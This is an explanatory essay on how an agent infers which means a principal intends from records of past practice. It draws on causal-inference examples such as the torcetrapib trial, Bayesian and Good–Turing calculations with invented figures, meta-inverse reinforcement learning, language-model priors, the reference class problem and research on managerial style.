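VanderWeele and Hernan discuss an example from Taubman and colleagues, who in 2008 considered how much heart disease there would be if everyone exercised for at least 30 minutes a day. Under a "threshold" intervention, anyone who does less moves up to exactly 30 minutes. Under a "representative" intervention, each of these people gets a duration drawn at random from those of similar people who already exercise for at least 30 minutes. Both satisfy the instruction, but the second puts some people well above the minimum, because some people who already meet it exercise for much longer.

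Young, Logan and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Probability Weighted Estimation of Risk Under Representative Interventions in Observational Studies*, showed that fairly simple weighting methods can estimate risk under representative interventions. They used these methods to study lifestyle and the 28-year risk of coronary heart disease in the Nurses' Health Study. *Intervention treatment distributions that depend on the observed treatment process* (2021) describes the draw more exactly. At each point in time, a treatment is drawn from those of people with the same measured history whose treatment at that time was at or above the cutoff. The finance director does something close to this when he looks up how companies with a similar history cut costs by at least a tenth.

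A representative intervention reproduces the whole mix of means, whereas an agent acting for one company will probably pick the most common one. Suppose, in the cholesterol case, that 60 of 100 earlier patients lost 5 units each of LDL and HDL, and their risk scores fell by 5. The other 40 lost 12.5 units of LDL and gained 2.5 of HDL, and their scores fell by 27.5. Every patient's total cholesterol fell by 10, and the average fall in risk was again 14. A doctor who read only the averages would expect a fall of 10 in cholesterol to lower risk by 14, but the more common treatment would lower it by only 5. To use the argument, an agent needs outcomes for each means separately, or at least some reason to think that the common means worked about as well as the average.

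VanderWeele and Hernan warn that "treatment is better than control" always refers to the current policies for assigning versions, and a rarely used version of the control could still be better than every version of the treatment. For the head's company, a rare version of leaving costs alone might be to raise prices. The record could accurately show that companies that cut costs did better on average than those that didn't, even if the few that raised prices did best of all.

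### A new means that moved the targets

The drug torcetrapib is an example of a new means that moves the measured quantities in the desired direction. It blocks CETP, a protein that transfers cholesterol from HDL to LDL. *Unravelling HDL* reports that people with gene variants that reduce CETP activity had higher HDL, lower LDL and less cardiovascular disease. A drug that reduced CETP activity therefore seemed promising.

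The ILLUMINATE trial randomly assigned 15,067 patients to a statin (the established kind of cholesterol-lowering drug) alone or with torcetrapib. *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors* reports that HDL cholesterol rose by 72.1 per cent from its starting level in the torcetrapib group, and *Unravelling HDL* reports that LDL fell by nearly 25 per cent compared with placebo. Both changes would have improved patients' results on the invented risk score.

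The researchers testing torcetrapib had planned to follow patients for about four and a half years, according to *Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data*. The trial ended on 2 December 2006, after a median follow-up of 550 days, because more patients on the drug were dying or having cardiovascular events. *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics* reports absolute increases of 1.2 percentage points in cardiovascular events and 0.4 points in mortality.

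Researchers disagree about why torcetrapib led to extra deaths. In RADIANCE 1, another trial of the drug, systolic blood pressure rose by 2.8 mm Hg (*Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events*). *Obicetrapib*, a review of a later CETP inhibitor, links the deaths to "off-target" effects of torcetrapib's unusual structure, meaning effects unrelated to CETP. *High-Density Lipoprotein* considers this unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the off-target effects would have had to cancel all the benefit predicted from lower LDL and higher HDL and also cause the observed harm. Dalcetrapib, another CETP inhibitor, did not raise blood pressure, but it didn't reduce cardiovascular deaths either.

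If off-target effects were to blame, knowing how a change is divided between LDL and HDL is not enough, because a drug can also harm patients by other routes, which the weighted sum leaves out. VanderWeele and Hernan's notation can account for those routes because it attaches the outcome to the means itself. If the dissenters are right, raising HDL with a drug does less good than one would expect from comparing people with high and low HDL. Either way, a doctor has a reason to prefer treatments whose effect on deaths is already known, because that effect includes any harm from unidentified side effects.

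One failed drug cannot show that new means usually fail. *Evidence-based goals in LDL-C reduction* describes positive outcomes in the IMPROVE-IT, OSLER and ODYSSEY studies, which tested other non-statin ways of lowering LDL. It also describes disappointing results for niacin. Niacin had already reduced non-fatal heart attacks in men with raised LDL who took it alone, but it failed to reduce cardiovascular disease or deaths when doctors added it to statins. Because the men in the earlier study weren't taking statins, their results were weak evidence of how niacin would work when added to them.

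ILLUMINATE at least had a comparison group, and the harm showed up within two years. A finance director who tries an untested way of cutting costs has nothing to compare his company with, so if it declines, he may blame the market.

### Reasons behind the record

The people in the record had reasons for choosing their means, and those reasons may explain the results. Suppose only companies with a strong market position can get better terms from suppliers. Those companies would have prospered anyway, so the record will make renegotiation look effective even if it did nothing. A finance director at a weak company who copies them will lack their bargaining power.

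Tsao and colleagues make the same point about treating the observed mix as an intervention. They write that anyone who waits for the total to reach the desired value by itself and then looks at the outcome "mistakes a sampling technique for an experimental intervention". If a hidden cause affects both the components and the outcome, the total will appear to matter even when none of its components affects the outcome.

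VanderWeele and Hernan work out which of these causes an analyst has to adjust for. A patient's health plan, for example, may affect both whether she has surgery and which surgeon operates, without otherwise affecting her health. An analyst estimating the overall effect of surgery has to adjust for the plan, because patients who are more likely to have surgery may also be more likely to get a particular surgeon. In the company's trade, a bank that demands cost cuts and insists on layoffs would be the same kind of cause. An analyst who knows which means each company used can leave out such a cause when comparing two means, but still has to adjust for anything that affects both the choice of means and the outcome.

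An intervention can copy the observed mix while cutting it off from its causes. Tsao and colleagues call the result a "natural" component intervention distribution. With Gaussian variables and linear effects, d_j is the covariance of component j with the total, divided by the variance of the total. If LDL has a variance of 16 across patients, HDL has a variance of 4, and the two vary independently, the d-values are 16/20 = 0.8 and 4/20 = 0.2, and the effect is again 1.4 per unit.

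But those shares describe how patients with different totals differ from one another, not how any patient lowered his total, and the two can differ greatly. In the hypothetical cholesterol example of Spirtes and Scheines, a total is medium if either LDL or HDL is high and the other is low. Their probabilities imply that about 73 per cent of people with a medium total have the harmful combination of high LDL and low HDL. As a result, about 61 per cent of the medium group have heart disease, compared with 40 per cent of those with a low total and 30 per cent of those with a high one. A doctor who saw only these rates would try to keep patients away from a medium total. Yet a treatment that produced a medium total through high HDL and low LDL would lower the risk to 10 per cent, while one that produced it through low HDL and high LDL would raise the risk to 80 per cent.

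A means can also work differently when somebody chooses it than when somebody else imposes it. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of breastfeeding. Mothers who start vary in whether they continue for three months and whether they supplement, so getting mothers to start may lead to different infant weights than when they decide to start themselves. Heads who chose layoffs presumably planned for them and defended them to their staff. If the finance director chooses layoffs on this head's behalf, the head may do neither.

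### A total wanted for its own sake

The argument does not apply when the principal cares only about the total. If the head's loan agreement requires operating costs to fall below a certain figure by December, it makes no difference whether companies that froze hiring were stronger three years later. The record may still help the finance director guess what the head had in mind, but it gives the head no reason to prefer the usual means.

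Many principals have both kinds of reason. The head may need to satisfy the bank this year and also believe that leaner companies do better. To judge how much the second reason matters to her, the finance director could imagine telling her that the companies she read about had prospered because a competitor went bankrupt. If she would still want the 10 per cent cut, she probably cares mainly about the loan. If she would hesitate, the news would count against cutting costs at all, and using the same means as those companies would not change that.

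## How does a record of past practice become a probability?

The finance director has to turn the record into probabilities, whatever his reason for consulting it. Suppose he finds 100 similar companies that cut costs by about a tenth. Forty froze hiring, 30 renegotiated with suppliers, 20 laid people off, eight deferred maintenance and two did something else. Suppose also that the head said slightly more than before: "Cut costs by 10 per cent without hurting service." He needs a way to combine the counts with her words. He also needs to correct the counts, because they show what the companies did and he wants to know what their heads intended.

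### Bayes' rule for means

The standard way to combine the two is Bayes' rule. For each means m, and for the words w that the head used:

P(m | w) ∝ P(w | m) × P(m)

P(m) is the prior, here the share of companies in the reference class that used m. P(w | m) is the likelihood, the probability that a principal who intended m would have used these words. P(m | w) is the posterior, the probability that the principal intended m given that she used these words. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The finance director multiplies the likelihood by the prior for each means, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the posteriors add up to 1.

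Here is the calculation for her order, with invented numbers throughout:

| Means | Prior | Chance that a head who intends it adds "without hurting service" | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring freeze | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 31% |
| New supplier terms | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.150 | 57% |
| Layoffs | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.020 | 8% |
| Deferred maintenance | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.008 | 3% |
| Other | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.004 | 2% |

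The products add up to 0.262, and the posteriors add up to 101 per cent because of rounding. A freeze is the usual means, and is a third more common in the record than new supplier terms. But a head who wants new supplier terms is two and a half times as likely to mention service as one who wants a freeze. Once the head has mentioned service, new supplier terms are therefore almost twice as probable as a freeze.

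Only the ratios between the likelihoods matter. If the finance director halved all five, the posteriors would stay the same, so he doesn't need to know how often heads mention service in general. But he counted the priors and guessed the likelihoods, and the result is sensitive to those guesses. If he had guessed 0.4 for the freeze instead of 0.2, its product would be 0.160 and it would narrowly stay in first place.

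He could also guess the likelihoods badly by estimating how well each means protects service instead of how probable the words are if the head intends that means. A head who plans layoffs knows that they threaten service, and she may add the warning for that reason. If half of such heads would add it, the posterior for layoffs rises from 8 to 29 per cent, above the freeze, which falls to 23.

Some AI systems get their likelihoods from a language model. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026), a comparison of methods for recognising people's intentions, describes one called CLIPS, in which a language model scores how likely an instruction would be under each plan the person might have. The finance director can do something similar by imagining what a head would have said under each of the five plans.

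The rule can also quantify Grice's point about silence. Suppose the head had stopped at "10 per cent". Perhaps 80 per cent of heads who want a freeze would give the order that way, but only 5 per cent of those who want something no company has tried. The bare order would then multiply the prior odds of a freeze over an untried means by 16.

Linguists and cognitive scientists have used this rule to build an account of conversation called the Rational Speech Act framework. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) applies the framework to alerts in a time-critical task and points out that one listener may have a prior strong enough to settle what a message means when the same message leaves another unsure. A finance director with twenty years' experience may therefore hear a clear order where a newcomer hears a vague one.

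The speaker also has her own expectations. *PleaSQLarify* (2026), on database queries in everyday language, gives the speaker and the listener separate priors over what a request might mean. If the head has just come from an industry where everybody cuts costs by layoffs, she may not mention layoffs because they seem obvious to her. The finance director, relying on his 100 companies, would then arrive at a freeze she never considered.

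He might also be quite sure of it. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) separates uncertainty from misunderstanding, because a listener can be unsure and still act on the right meaning, or be nearly certain of the wrong one. Bayes' rule doesn't correct a faulty count, so a posterior of 57 per cent is only as reliable as the numbers used to calculate it.

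### Correcting the count

Suppose that 15 of the 40 freezes took place in subsidiaries of one large group, whose headquarters had ordered a freeze everywhere. The heads of those subsidiaries had no choice, so the 15 entries reflect one decision by someone who didn't head any of them. If the finance director drops these entries, 25 of the remaining 85 companies froze hiring (29 per cent) and 30 renegotiated with suppliers (35 per cent). Renegotiation is then the most common means, even before the head's words about service are considered. With her words included, the posterior probability of renegotiation is 65 per cent, up from 57 per cent with the full record.

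Dropping the 15 companies assumes that, without the order, their heads would have chosen in the same proportions as the other 85, which may be wrong. If ten of them would have frozen hiring anyway and the other five would have gone to their suppliers, the two means would tie at 35 companies each. If this head's company belonged to the same group, the finance director should give those 15 entries more weight than any others, because the head would be under the same order.

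Some companies acted as they did only after another approach had failed. Suppose nine of the 20 that laid people off had first asked their suppliers for better terms and been refused. The record lists them under layoffs, although their heads had wanted to renegotiate. To estimate what this head intends in January, the finance director should count those nine under suppliers. But if her suppliers refuse in March, those nine become his most useful entries, because they show what other heads did next. He loses this information if he records only the final result.

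The record also undercounts means that companies keep quiet about. A company that lays off a tenth of its staff may have to notify the authorities, and the local paper will probably report it, but companies don't announce that they are putting off a boiler service for another year. If only a third of the companies that deferred maintenance appear in the finance director's sources, while the other means always appear, his eight cases of deferred maintenance represent about 24. In general, he should divide the count for each means by the probability that a case of that kind gets into the record.

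With all three corrections, the invented count changes like this:

| Means | Recorded | Without the imposed freezes | By first choice | With unrecorded cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring freeze | 40 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| New supplier terms | 30 | 30 | 39 | 39 |
| Layoffs | 20 | 20 | 11 | 11 |
| Deferred maintenance | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Other | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 85 | 85 | 101 |

Deferred maintenance started as a distant fourth and is now almost tied with the freeze. But if finance directors rather than heads chose half of the 24 deferrals, he should remove those 12 from the count.

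He will rarely know figures such as "a third", but he can sometimes estimate them by comparing sources with different gaps. For example, maintenance contractors know which customers cancelled, and annual accounts may show an unannounced fall in repair spending. Failed attempts are harder to find. A company that proposed sharing vans with a competitor and was turned down has nothing to report, and a company that cut too deeply and closed may have disappeared from the trade directory, along with any record of what it tried. Where he can't estimate a correction, he can try a few values and see whether the ranking changes. In this case, new supplier terms rank first with or without the last two corrections, so he doesn't need to spend a month investigating boilers.

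### Means that nobody has used yet

Raw shares have another fault, which more care with the entries won't fix. They add up to 100 per cent over the means in the record, so every other means gets zero. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) calls the probability that belongs to the unobserved kinds the "missing" mass. Under Bayes' rule, a means with a prior of zero has a posterior of zero whatever the head says, because zero times any likelihood is zero. Even if she asked the finance director to ring the competitor about the vans, the formula would still rule out the van-sharing pact.

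So he needs to keep some probability in reserve, and the number of one-off cases suggests how much. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, showed that the chance that the next case will be of a new kind is approximately

n₁ / N

where N is the number of cases so far and n₁ is the number of kinds that have turned up exactly once. Good was writing about samples of animal species and gave Alan Turing most of the credit, so statisticians call it the Good–Turing estimate.

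Suppose that early in his search the finance director had found only 20 companies. Eight froze hiring, six renegotiated with suppliers, four laid people off, one sold its head office and rented it back, and one closed on Mondays. Two means appeared only once, so the estimated chance that the next company used a means not yet seen is 2/20, or 10 per cent. If the 20 cases arrived in random order, the last one added a new means only if it was the office sale or the Monday closing, and the chance of that is 2 in 20. The twenty-first case should be about as likely to add a new means as the twentieth was.

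He then scales down the shares of the means he has seen so that they total 90 per cent. The freeze falls from 40 to 36 per cent, suppliers from 30 to 27, layoffs from 20 to 18, and the two one-offs from 5 to 4.5 each. With the full record of 100 companies, if the two "other" cases differed from each other, they would be the only one-offs and the reserve would be 2 per cent.

One of Good's examples uses 385 chess games published in the British Chess Magazine in 1951. He counted two openings as the same only if their first six moves matched in the same order, and found 174 openings, of which 126 occurred only once. Those 126 made up about 33 per cent of the games, so a player who learned all 174 openings could expect to recognise the opening in about 67 per cent of future games. A player who learned only the 48 that occurred at least twice would recognise 55 per cent. Good also estimated that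 an opening seen once accounts for about 0.1 per cent of games on average, less than half of its raw share of 1 in 385. Scaling every share by the same factor, as the finance director did, therefore probably overestimates the probability of anything seen only once.

Good gave these figures "assuming that the sample was random". Magazine editors presumably prefer interesting games, so the magazine may have contained more odd openings than an ordinary club evening would. A record the finance director builds from the business press has the same weakness. The formula does not correct for this weakness, and it cannot detect a means that companies always conceal, because such a means never appears in the record even once.

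Good also called his six-move rule arbitrary, and the estimate depends on rules like it. If he had compared ten moves instead of six, more openings would have been unique and the estimate would have risen. Likewise, a finance director who treats "freeze hiring in the offices until June" and "freeze hiring everywhere" as separate means will find more one-offs and keep a larger reserve. It makes sense to separate two versions only if the head would care which one she got.

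An older method adds a constant, k, to every count. If a kind has turned up r times in N cases and there are s kinds altogether, its estimated share is (r + k)/(N + ks). Good objected that this requires knowing s. In the example of the 20 companies, the reserve for untried means would depend on how many means the finance director thinks to list. With k equal to 1, if he lists ten, five of them untried, the untried ones get 5/30 of the probability, about 17 per cent. If he thinks longer and lists twenty, fifteen of them untried, they get 15/40, about 38 per cent.

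The Good–Turing estimate avoids that problem but is unstable in small samples. If a second company had closed on Mondays instead of freezing hiring, only one means would have appeared only once, and the reserve would have halved to 5 per cent. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, propose a correction that moves the estimate towards one half, and moves it further when kinds seen only once make up more of the observed probability. In their worked example, a language model answered the same question about oil producers 15 times. The answers had six different meanings, three of which appeared once. The plain estimate was 0.20, the corrected one 0.204, and the true value 0.21.

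In 360 experiments, the correction helped most where samples were small and full of one-offs. The plain formula, n₁/N, sometimes did slightly better where a few kinds dominated and the rest were scattered, provided the number of one-offs was stable. A trade's repertoire probably looks like that, so with 100 companies the finance director loses little by using the plain formula. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that no estimator of the missing probability is reliable for every distribution of kinds, so any method needs some assumption about that distribution.

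The finance director can't tell from the reserve which untried means the head might want, so he needs evidence about her. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a system for robots that help people whose goals may not have been listed in advance. In their example, someone in a kitchen says she wants a quick Italian dinner and boils water, and the robot uses both her words and her actions to judge that pasta is more likely. The head's behaviour can help in the same way. If she has lunch with the competitor's head twice in a week, the van-sharing pact should get more than an equal share of the 2 per cent.

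### Learning a prior from many people

Counting works when there are five named means to choose from, but it fails when every case is slightly different, as when people drive home by different routes or spread a cut over forty budget lines in different proportions. Machine-learning researchers have looked for ways to learn a prior from such data.

One early method comes from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a demonstrator's reward function from demonstrations of a task. The reward function scores how good each situation is, and the demonstrator is trying to maximise that score. Many reward functions fit a handful of demonstrations, so Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used demonstrations of other tasks to narrow the choice.

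Their program starts from a set of parameters θ, which define a provisional reward function. For each training task T, it adjusts θ slightly to fit some of the demonstrations:

φ_T = θ − α∇L_train(θ)

L_train measures how badly the reward function fits those demonstrations, ∇L_train(θ) is the direction in which the misfit grows fastest, and α sets the size of the step. The program then checks how well the adjusted parameters φ_T fit other demonstrations of the same task, and changes θ to make this second fit as good as possible across all the training tasks. The resulting θ is a starting point from which a few demonstrations are enough to reach a good reward function for a new task.

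This works as a prior because the program takes only a limited number of steps, so it tends to reach reward functions close to θ. For simple models, the procedure is mathematically the same as Bayesian inference with a bell-shaped prior centred on θ. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that for the deep networks they used, the equivalence is only a coarse approximation.

They tested the method in simulated houses, where the program had to infer that an agent should go to some object or place, or carry an object from one place to another. After training on 1,004 tasks, it received five demonstrations of each new one. These were the success rates:

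| Method | New tasks in familiar houses | Tasks in unfamiliar houses |
|---|---|---|
| Learned starting point, then five demonstrations | 77.3% | 82.6% |
| No prior, five demonstrations | 65.4% | 76.5% |
| Starting point fitted to the average task, then five demonstrations | 60.8% | 73.3% |
| Learned starting point alone | 20.7% | 25.3% |

The learned prior helped, but not much until the program had seen someone perform the new task. The simulated tasks differed in which object the agent should fetch and where it should take it, and nobody could guess these from other tasks. This limitation matters less for the finance director, because companies in one trade mostly choose from the same few means.

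The program that started from the average of all earlier tasks did worse than one with no prior. An average can describe a practice that nobody followed. If half of the heads take the whole saving from hiring and half take it from suppliers, the average is an even split between the two. A table of frequencies avoids this mistake because it counts the two groups separately.

In a second set of tests, with a simpler navigation game, learning from scratch did as well as starting from a prior once the program had 20 or more demonstrations of the new task. A prior helps most when there is little evidence about the particular person.

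Xu and colleagues assume that demonstrators behave in ways that score well on their own reward functions, apart from some random error. Their method would therefore treat a freeze imposed by headquarters as one that the head wanted. The record still needs to be corrected for such constraints, even when the prior is learned in a more elaborate way.

### Later methods

*Generalize and Guide* (2026) contrasts Xu and colleagues' approach with methods that infer a hidden label for each task and let the reward function depend on it. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2025) extends the hidden-label approach to models of very large populations. Its program trains on demonstrations from a mixture of tasks, without labels showing which task each came from or information on how common each task is, and learns to infer the label for a new demonstration.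 The finance director's record may be such a mixture. Some heads cut costs to make the company attractive to a buyer and others to keep it going for another thirty years, and the two groups probably favour different means. If he can work out which group this head resembles, he can use that group's frequencies instead of the pooled ones.

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, try to learn what individual users want from a language model by treating each user as a separate task, much as Xu and colleagues treated each errand in a house. They represent a user's taste as a weighted mixture of shared scoring functions, learn starting weights from many users, and adjust those weights using a few of a new user's choices. They also make users whose tastes are hard to learn count more in training, because the ordinary method tends to neglect them.

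The system in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) learns which preferences go together, such as wanting detailed explanations and wanting worked examples. It asks a new user a few questions, updates its estimates by Bayes' rule after each answer, and predicts preferences it never asked about. Its responses scored 80.8 per cent for agreement with what users wanted, compared with 68.5 per cent for a system trained by reinforcement learning. Its belief model had about 12,000 parameters, while the reinforcement-learning model had 8 billion. The users were simulated, so it is uncertain how well the result would hold for real people.

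The finance director could use the same idea if his record included more than the means each head chose. Suppose it showed that heads who protected their apprenticeship schemes rarely laid people off. If he learned that this head had just promised to keep hers, he could lower the probability he assigns to layoffs, even though she never mentioned them.

*Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) describes a task close to his. A household robot receives an instruction such as "Prepare an apple", which it could carry out in several ways, along with a few earlier demonstrations. It has to find the preference S that is most probable given the demonstrations, the instruction and the surroundings:

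Ŝ = arg max P(S | demonstrations, instruction, surroundings)

The robot then acts on Ŝ alone, discarding the rest of the posterior. That is reasonable for an apple, but in the cost example it would reduce the five probabilities to "suppliers" and omit the 43 per cent chance that the head meant something else.

### When there is no record

If an agent has no record, perhaps because the business is new or its competitors publish nothing, it could ask a language model what people in the principal's position usually want. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) compared that approach with a prior fitted to other people's recorded choices.

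Arcanjo and colleagues used seven datasets on choices such as trains, cars, beers and credit cards. For each person, they used a language model to generate estimates of trade-offs in familiar terms, such as how much the person would pay to save an hour of travel, and converted these into a prior. For the alternative prior, they fitted a statistical model to the choices of everyone outside the test group. That model estimates how strongly people care about each feature on average and how much they differ from one another.

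The prior from recorded choices was generally better than the language model's. In data on real trips in London, the recorded-choice prior predicted 71 per cent of a new traveller's choices between walking, cycling, driving and public transport before the model had seen any of them. The language model's prior predicted 62 per cent when it included facts such as the traveller's age and whether he owned a car, and 47 per cent when it did not. Random guessing would give 25 per cent.

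Arcanjo and colleagues also calculated how many people would have to be surveyed to match the language model's prior. On a measure that penalises confident mistakes, the number was between about 6 and 40, depending on the dataset. Measured by the share of correct predictions, it was at most about six in every dataset except the one about beer. A finance director with no record of past practice could therefore start with a language model's guess, but should probably rely on comparable companies once he has found a few dozen. The comparison used fairly small language models, and the number might be higher for a stronger one.

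The language model was also greatly overconfident. When Arcanjo and colleagues asked it for a plausible range around each answer, they had to widen the ranges about sixteenfold before the prior would update properly on a person's actual choices. They eventually ignored the model's ranges and set the spread themselves. An agent who asks a language model how companies usually cut costs, and gets the answer "hiring freeze, 90 per cent", should spread much of that 90 per cent over the other means.

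According to Arcanjo and colleagues, a record of past choices is informative about a new person only if the people in it have preferences drawn from the same population as that person's and faced a comparable task. Xu and colleagues assume much the same about their simulated errands, and they could guarantee it by drawing the training and test tasks from one source. The finance director picked his 100 companies himself, so the accuracy of his probabilities depends on how well those companies meet these conditions.

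## Who counts as being in the principal's position?

The finance director called his 100 companies similar without saying how. They had all cut costs by about a tenth. But suppose the company head runs a family firm that is the only large employer in its town, and she has an engineering degree and a large bank loan. Each of these facts puts her in a different group of company heads, and the groups may have cut costs by different means, so the finance director has to decide which group's record to use before he counts anything.

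### One person, many classes

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. John Venn gave an early statement of it in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. He pointed out that everything has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. He imagined that living in Madeira harmed nine Englishmen out of ten but benefited nine consumptives out of ten. Both statistics apply to John Smith, a consumptive Englishman, but they support opposite conclusions about whether he should live there.

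*On the Reference Class Problem* (2014) quotes Hans Reichenbach's example of a forty-year-old man with tuberculosis, whose chance of dying depends on whether one looks at men of forty or at people with tuberculosis. Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, proposed taking "the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics", a rule many people still follow.

A frequency always belongs to a class, so anyone who defines probability as a frequency has to choose one. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the other major accounts of probability have the same problem, including those that define it by symmetry between outcomes, logical relations, physical tendencies or degrees of belief. Some versions avoid it, for example by permitting any degrees of belief that are consistent with each other, but Hájek replies that these versions don't explain why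 anyone should act on the resulting probabilities. If the finance director ignored the record and relied on his own sense of how likely layoffs were, he would still have to decide which facts about the head his estimate should reflect.

Hájek proposes treating every probability as conditional. The probability of layoffs given a family firm and the probability of layoffs given a large loan are then correct answers to two different questions. He concedes that anyone who has to act must still choose between them. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) likewise concludes that calling a probability a degree of belief solves nothing until we know which facts should constrain that belief.

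### A close fit or a large sample

Reichenbach asked for a narrow class and reliable statistics, but the finance director usually has to give up some of one to get the other. Suppose a trade association sends him records of 2,000 companies that cut costs by about a tenth. Sixty are family firms, and four of those are the only large employer in their town. The next table uses invented numbers, including the true share of company heads in each class who would choose layoffs, which he wouldn't know in practice.

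| Class | Cases | True share choosing layoffs | Misfit | Sampling error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All company heads | 2,000 | 45% | 30 points | 1.1 points | 30.0 points |
| Heads of family firms | 60 | 25% | 10 points | 5.6 points | 11.5 points |
| Heads of family firms in one-employer towns | 4 | 15% | 0 points | 17.9 points | 17.9 points |

The misfit is the distance from 15 per cent, the true share among the heads most like this one. The sampling error is the typical error from having only n cases:

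√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the true share. To get the combined error, one squares the misfit and the sampling error, adds them and takes the square root.

The full record gives a very precise figure for the wrong group. The four closest cases come from the right group, but the number that laid people off could easily be none, one or two. There is a 52 per cent chance that it is none, in which case a finance director who relied on those four alone would conclude that heads like his never lay anyone off. Family firms are the best of the three classes here, though the narrowest class would be very slightly better if it had ten cases.

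In practice the finance director can't see the misfit column, and Reichenbach's rule doesn't specify how many cases make statistics reliable. But he could combine two classes by counting the family-firm record as ten extra cases from one-employer towns and adding the four real ones. If none of the four used layoffs, his estimate is (10 × 0.25 + 0)/(10 + 4), or about 18 per cent. With the true shares in the table, this mixture has a combined error of about 10 points, lower than that of any single class. The number ten is a judgement, and he should choose a smaller one if he expects one-employer towns to be very different from other places.

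### Which features belong in the definition

A feature belongs in the definition of the class only if it affects the choice of means. The finance director could narrow the class further, to heads who also play tennis, but that would leave him with fewer cases and presumably wouldn't improve the fit.

When the head of a company orders costs to be cut, several kinds of feature plausibly affect who counts as being in her position. She may need her parent company's consent to make people redundant. Redundancy pay is due at once and the savings come later, so a company with no cash may be unable to afford redundancies. A head who is personally liable for accidents has a reason not to postpone a machine overhaul. Her training affects which means she knows how to use, and local law affects what each of them costs. The period matters too, since a record from twenty years ago may describe means that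 heads no longer use.

A job title may be a poor guide to whether two people are in the same position. A chief executive might own the whole company or work for a parent company that can easily dismiss them.

The finance director can check his guesses against the record. *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, a 2009 essay on statistical evidence in law, suggests borrowing the methods statisticians use to choose between models, such as Akaike's information criterion. He calculates how probable the recorded choices are if all 60 family firms share one rate of layoffs, and again if he splits the firms into two groups by some feature and gives each group its own rate. A second rate always fits the record at least as well, so the criterion favors the split only if it raises the natural logarithm of the probability by more than 1.

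Fifteen of the 60 family firms laid people off. These are four ways of splitting them, again with invented counts:

| Split | Layoffs in each part | Twice the gain | Keep the split? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head trained as an engineer, or not | 4 of 30, 11 of 30 | 4.5 | Yes |
| Odd or even street number | 7 of 30, 8 of 30 | 0.1 | No |
| One-employer town, or not | 0 of 4, 15 of 56 | 2.4 | Barely |
| The same, if one more of the four had used layoffs | 1 of 4, 14 of 56 | 0.0 | No |

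The test correctly rejects street numbers. But with only four cases, a single company's decision determines whether it accepts one-employer towns, so he is better off relying on what he knows about such towns.

The test also shows only that a feature is correlated with the choice of means, not that it affects the choice. Engineers may avoid layoffs because they tend to run companies that make machines, whose skilled staff are hard to replace. In that case the class should be people who run such companies, which excludes an engineer who runs a chain of shops.

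### The same manager in two companies

An agent can infer more from a principal's position if people who hold that position act alike. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, tested whether they do by following just over 500 top managers who worked for at least three years in each of two or more large American companies between 1969 and 1999. They first modeled a company's policy in a given year using the company itself, the year, and measures such as its size and profits. Then they added a separate term for each manager and measured how much the model's fit improved.

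Including the managers in the model raised the share of variation it explained (the adjusted R²) by more than four percentage points on average. Bertrand and Schoar also asked whether a manager who departed from the expected policy in the first company did so in the second. A carry-over of 1 would mean that the whole departure reappeared, and 0 that none of it did.

| Policy | Explained without managers | Explained with managers | Carry-over to the next company |
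|---|---|---|---|
| Capital investment | 91% | 96% | 0.05 |
| Number of acquisitions | 25% | 36% | 0.49 |
| Dividends as a share of earnings | 65% | 72% | 0.80 |
| Overheads as a share of sales | 46% | 83% | 0.14 |

The last row is their measure of cost-cutting. Chief executives accounted for the whole rise from 46 to 83 per cent, while the effects of finance chiefs were not distinguishable from zero. A manager's overheads in the first company explained only 3 per cent of the variation in the second, so the finance director shouldn't expect to learn much from how lean the head's last company was, even though the rise looks like strong evidence that cost-cutting depends on who is in charge. The measure is also a level of spending, which doesn't show whether she reached it through layoffs or through suppliers.

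Acquisitions come closer to a choice of means. A company can grow by buying other companies or by investing in its own plant and research, and Bertrand and Schoar found that managers who made more acquisitions invested less in plant and research. Companies averaged roughly 0.7 acquisitions a year. The quarter of managers least inclined to acquisitions made about 0.5 fewer a year than expected, and the quarter most inclined made about 0.4 more. An agent told by the head of a company to "grow by a tenth" would learn something about how she wants it done from what she did in her last job.

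The first column of percentages suggests that the people most nearly in the head's position may be those who had her job before her, though there are only a few of them. The model without managers already accounts for the company, so it reflects what that company did under other people. For capital investment, that history explains nearly everything.

Companies don't choose managers at random, and a board that already wants acquisitions may hire someone known for them. Bertrand and Schoar therefore don't claim to measure what managers cause. To check whether policies had changed before the manager arrived, they repeated the analysis as if each manager had joined the second company three years earlier than he did. Almost all the carry-over disappeared, so the policies mostly changed after he arrived.

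Bertrand and Schoar also found some support for including training and generation in the definition of the class. Managers with an MBA followed more aggressive strategies on average, and older generations were more conservative. Schoar, Yeung and Zuo (2020), in *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk*, found that managers also differ in how strongly their companies' returns move with the market, and traced part of the difference to whether a manager started her first job in a recession. But Bertrand and Schoar found no robust tendency for particular styles to cluster in fast-growing or slow-growing industries, so it may be hard to predict how a manager likes to run things from the industry alone.

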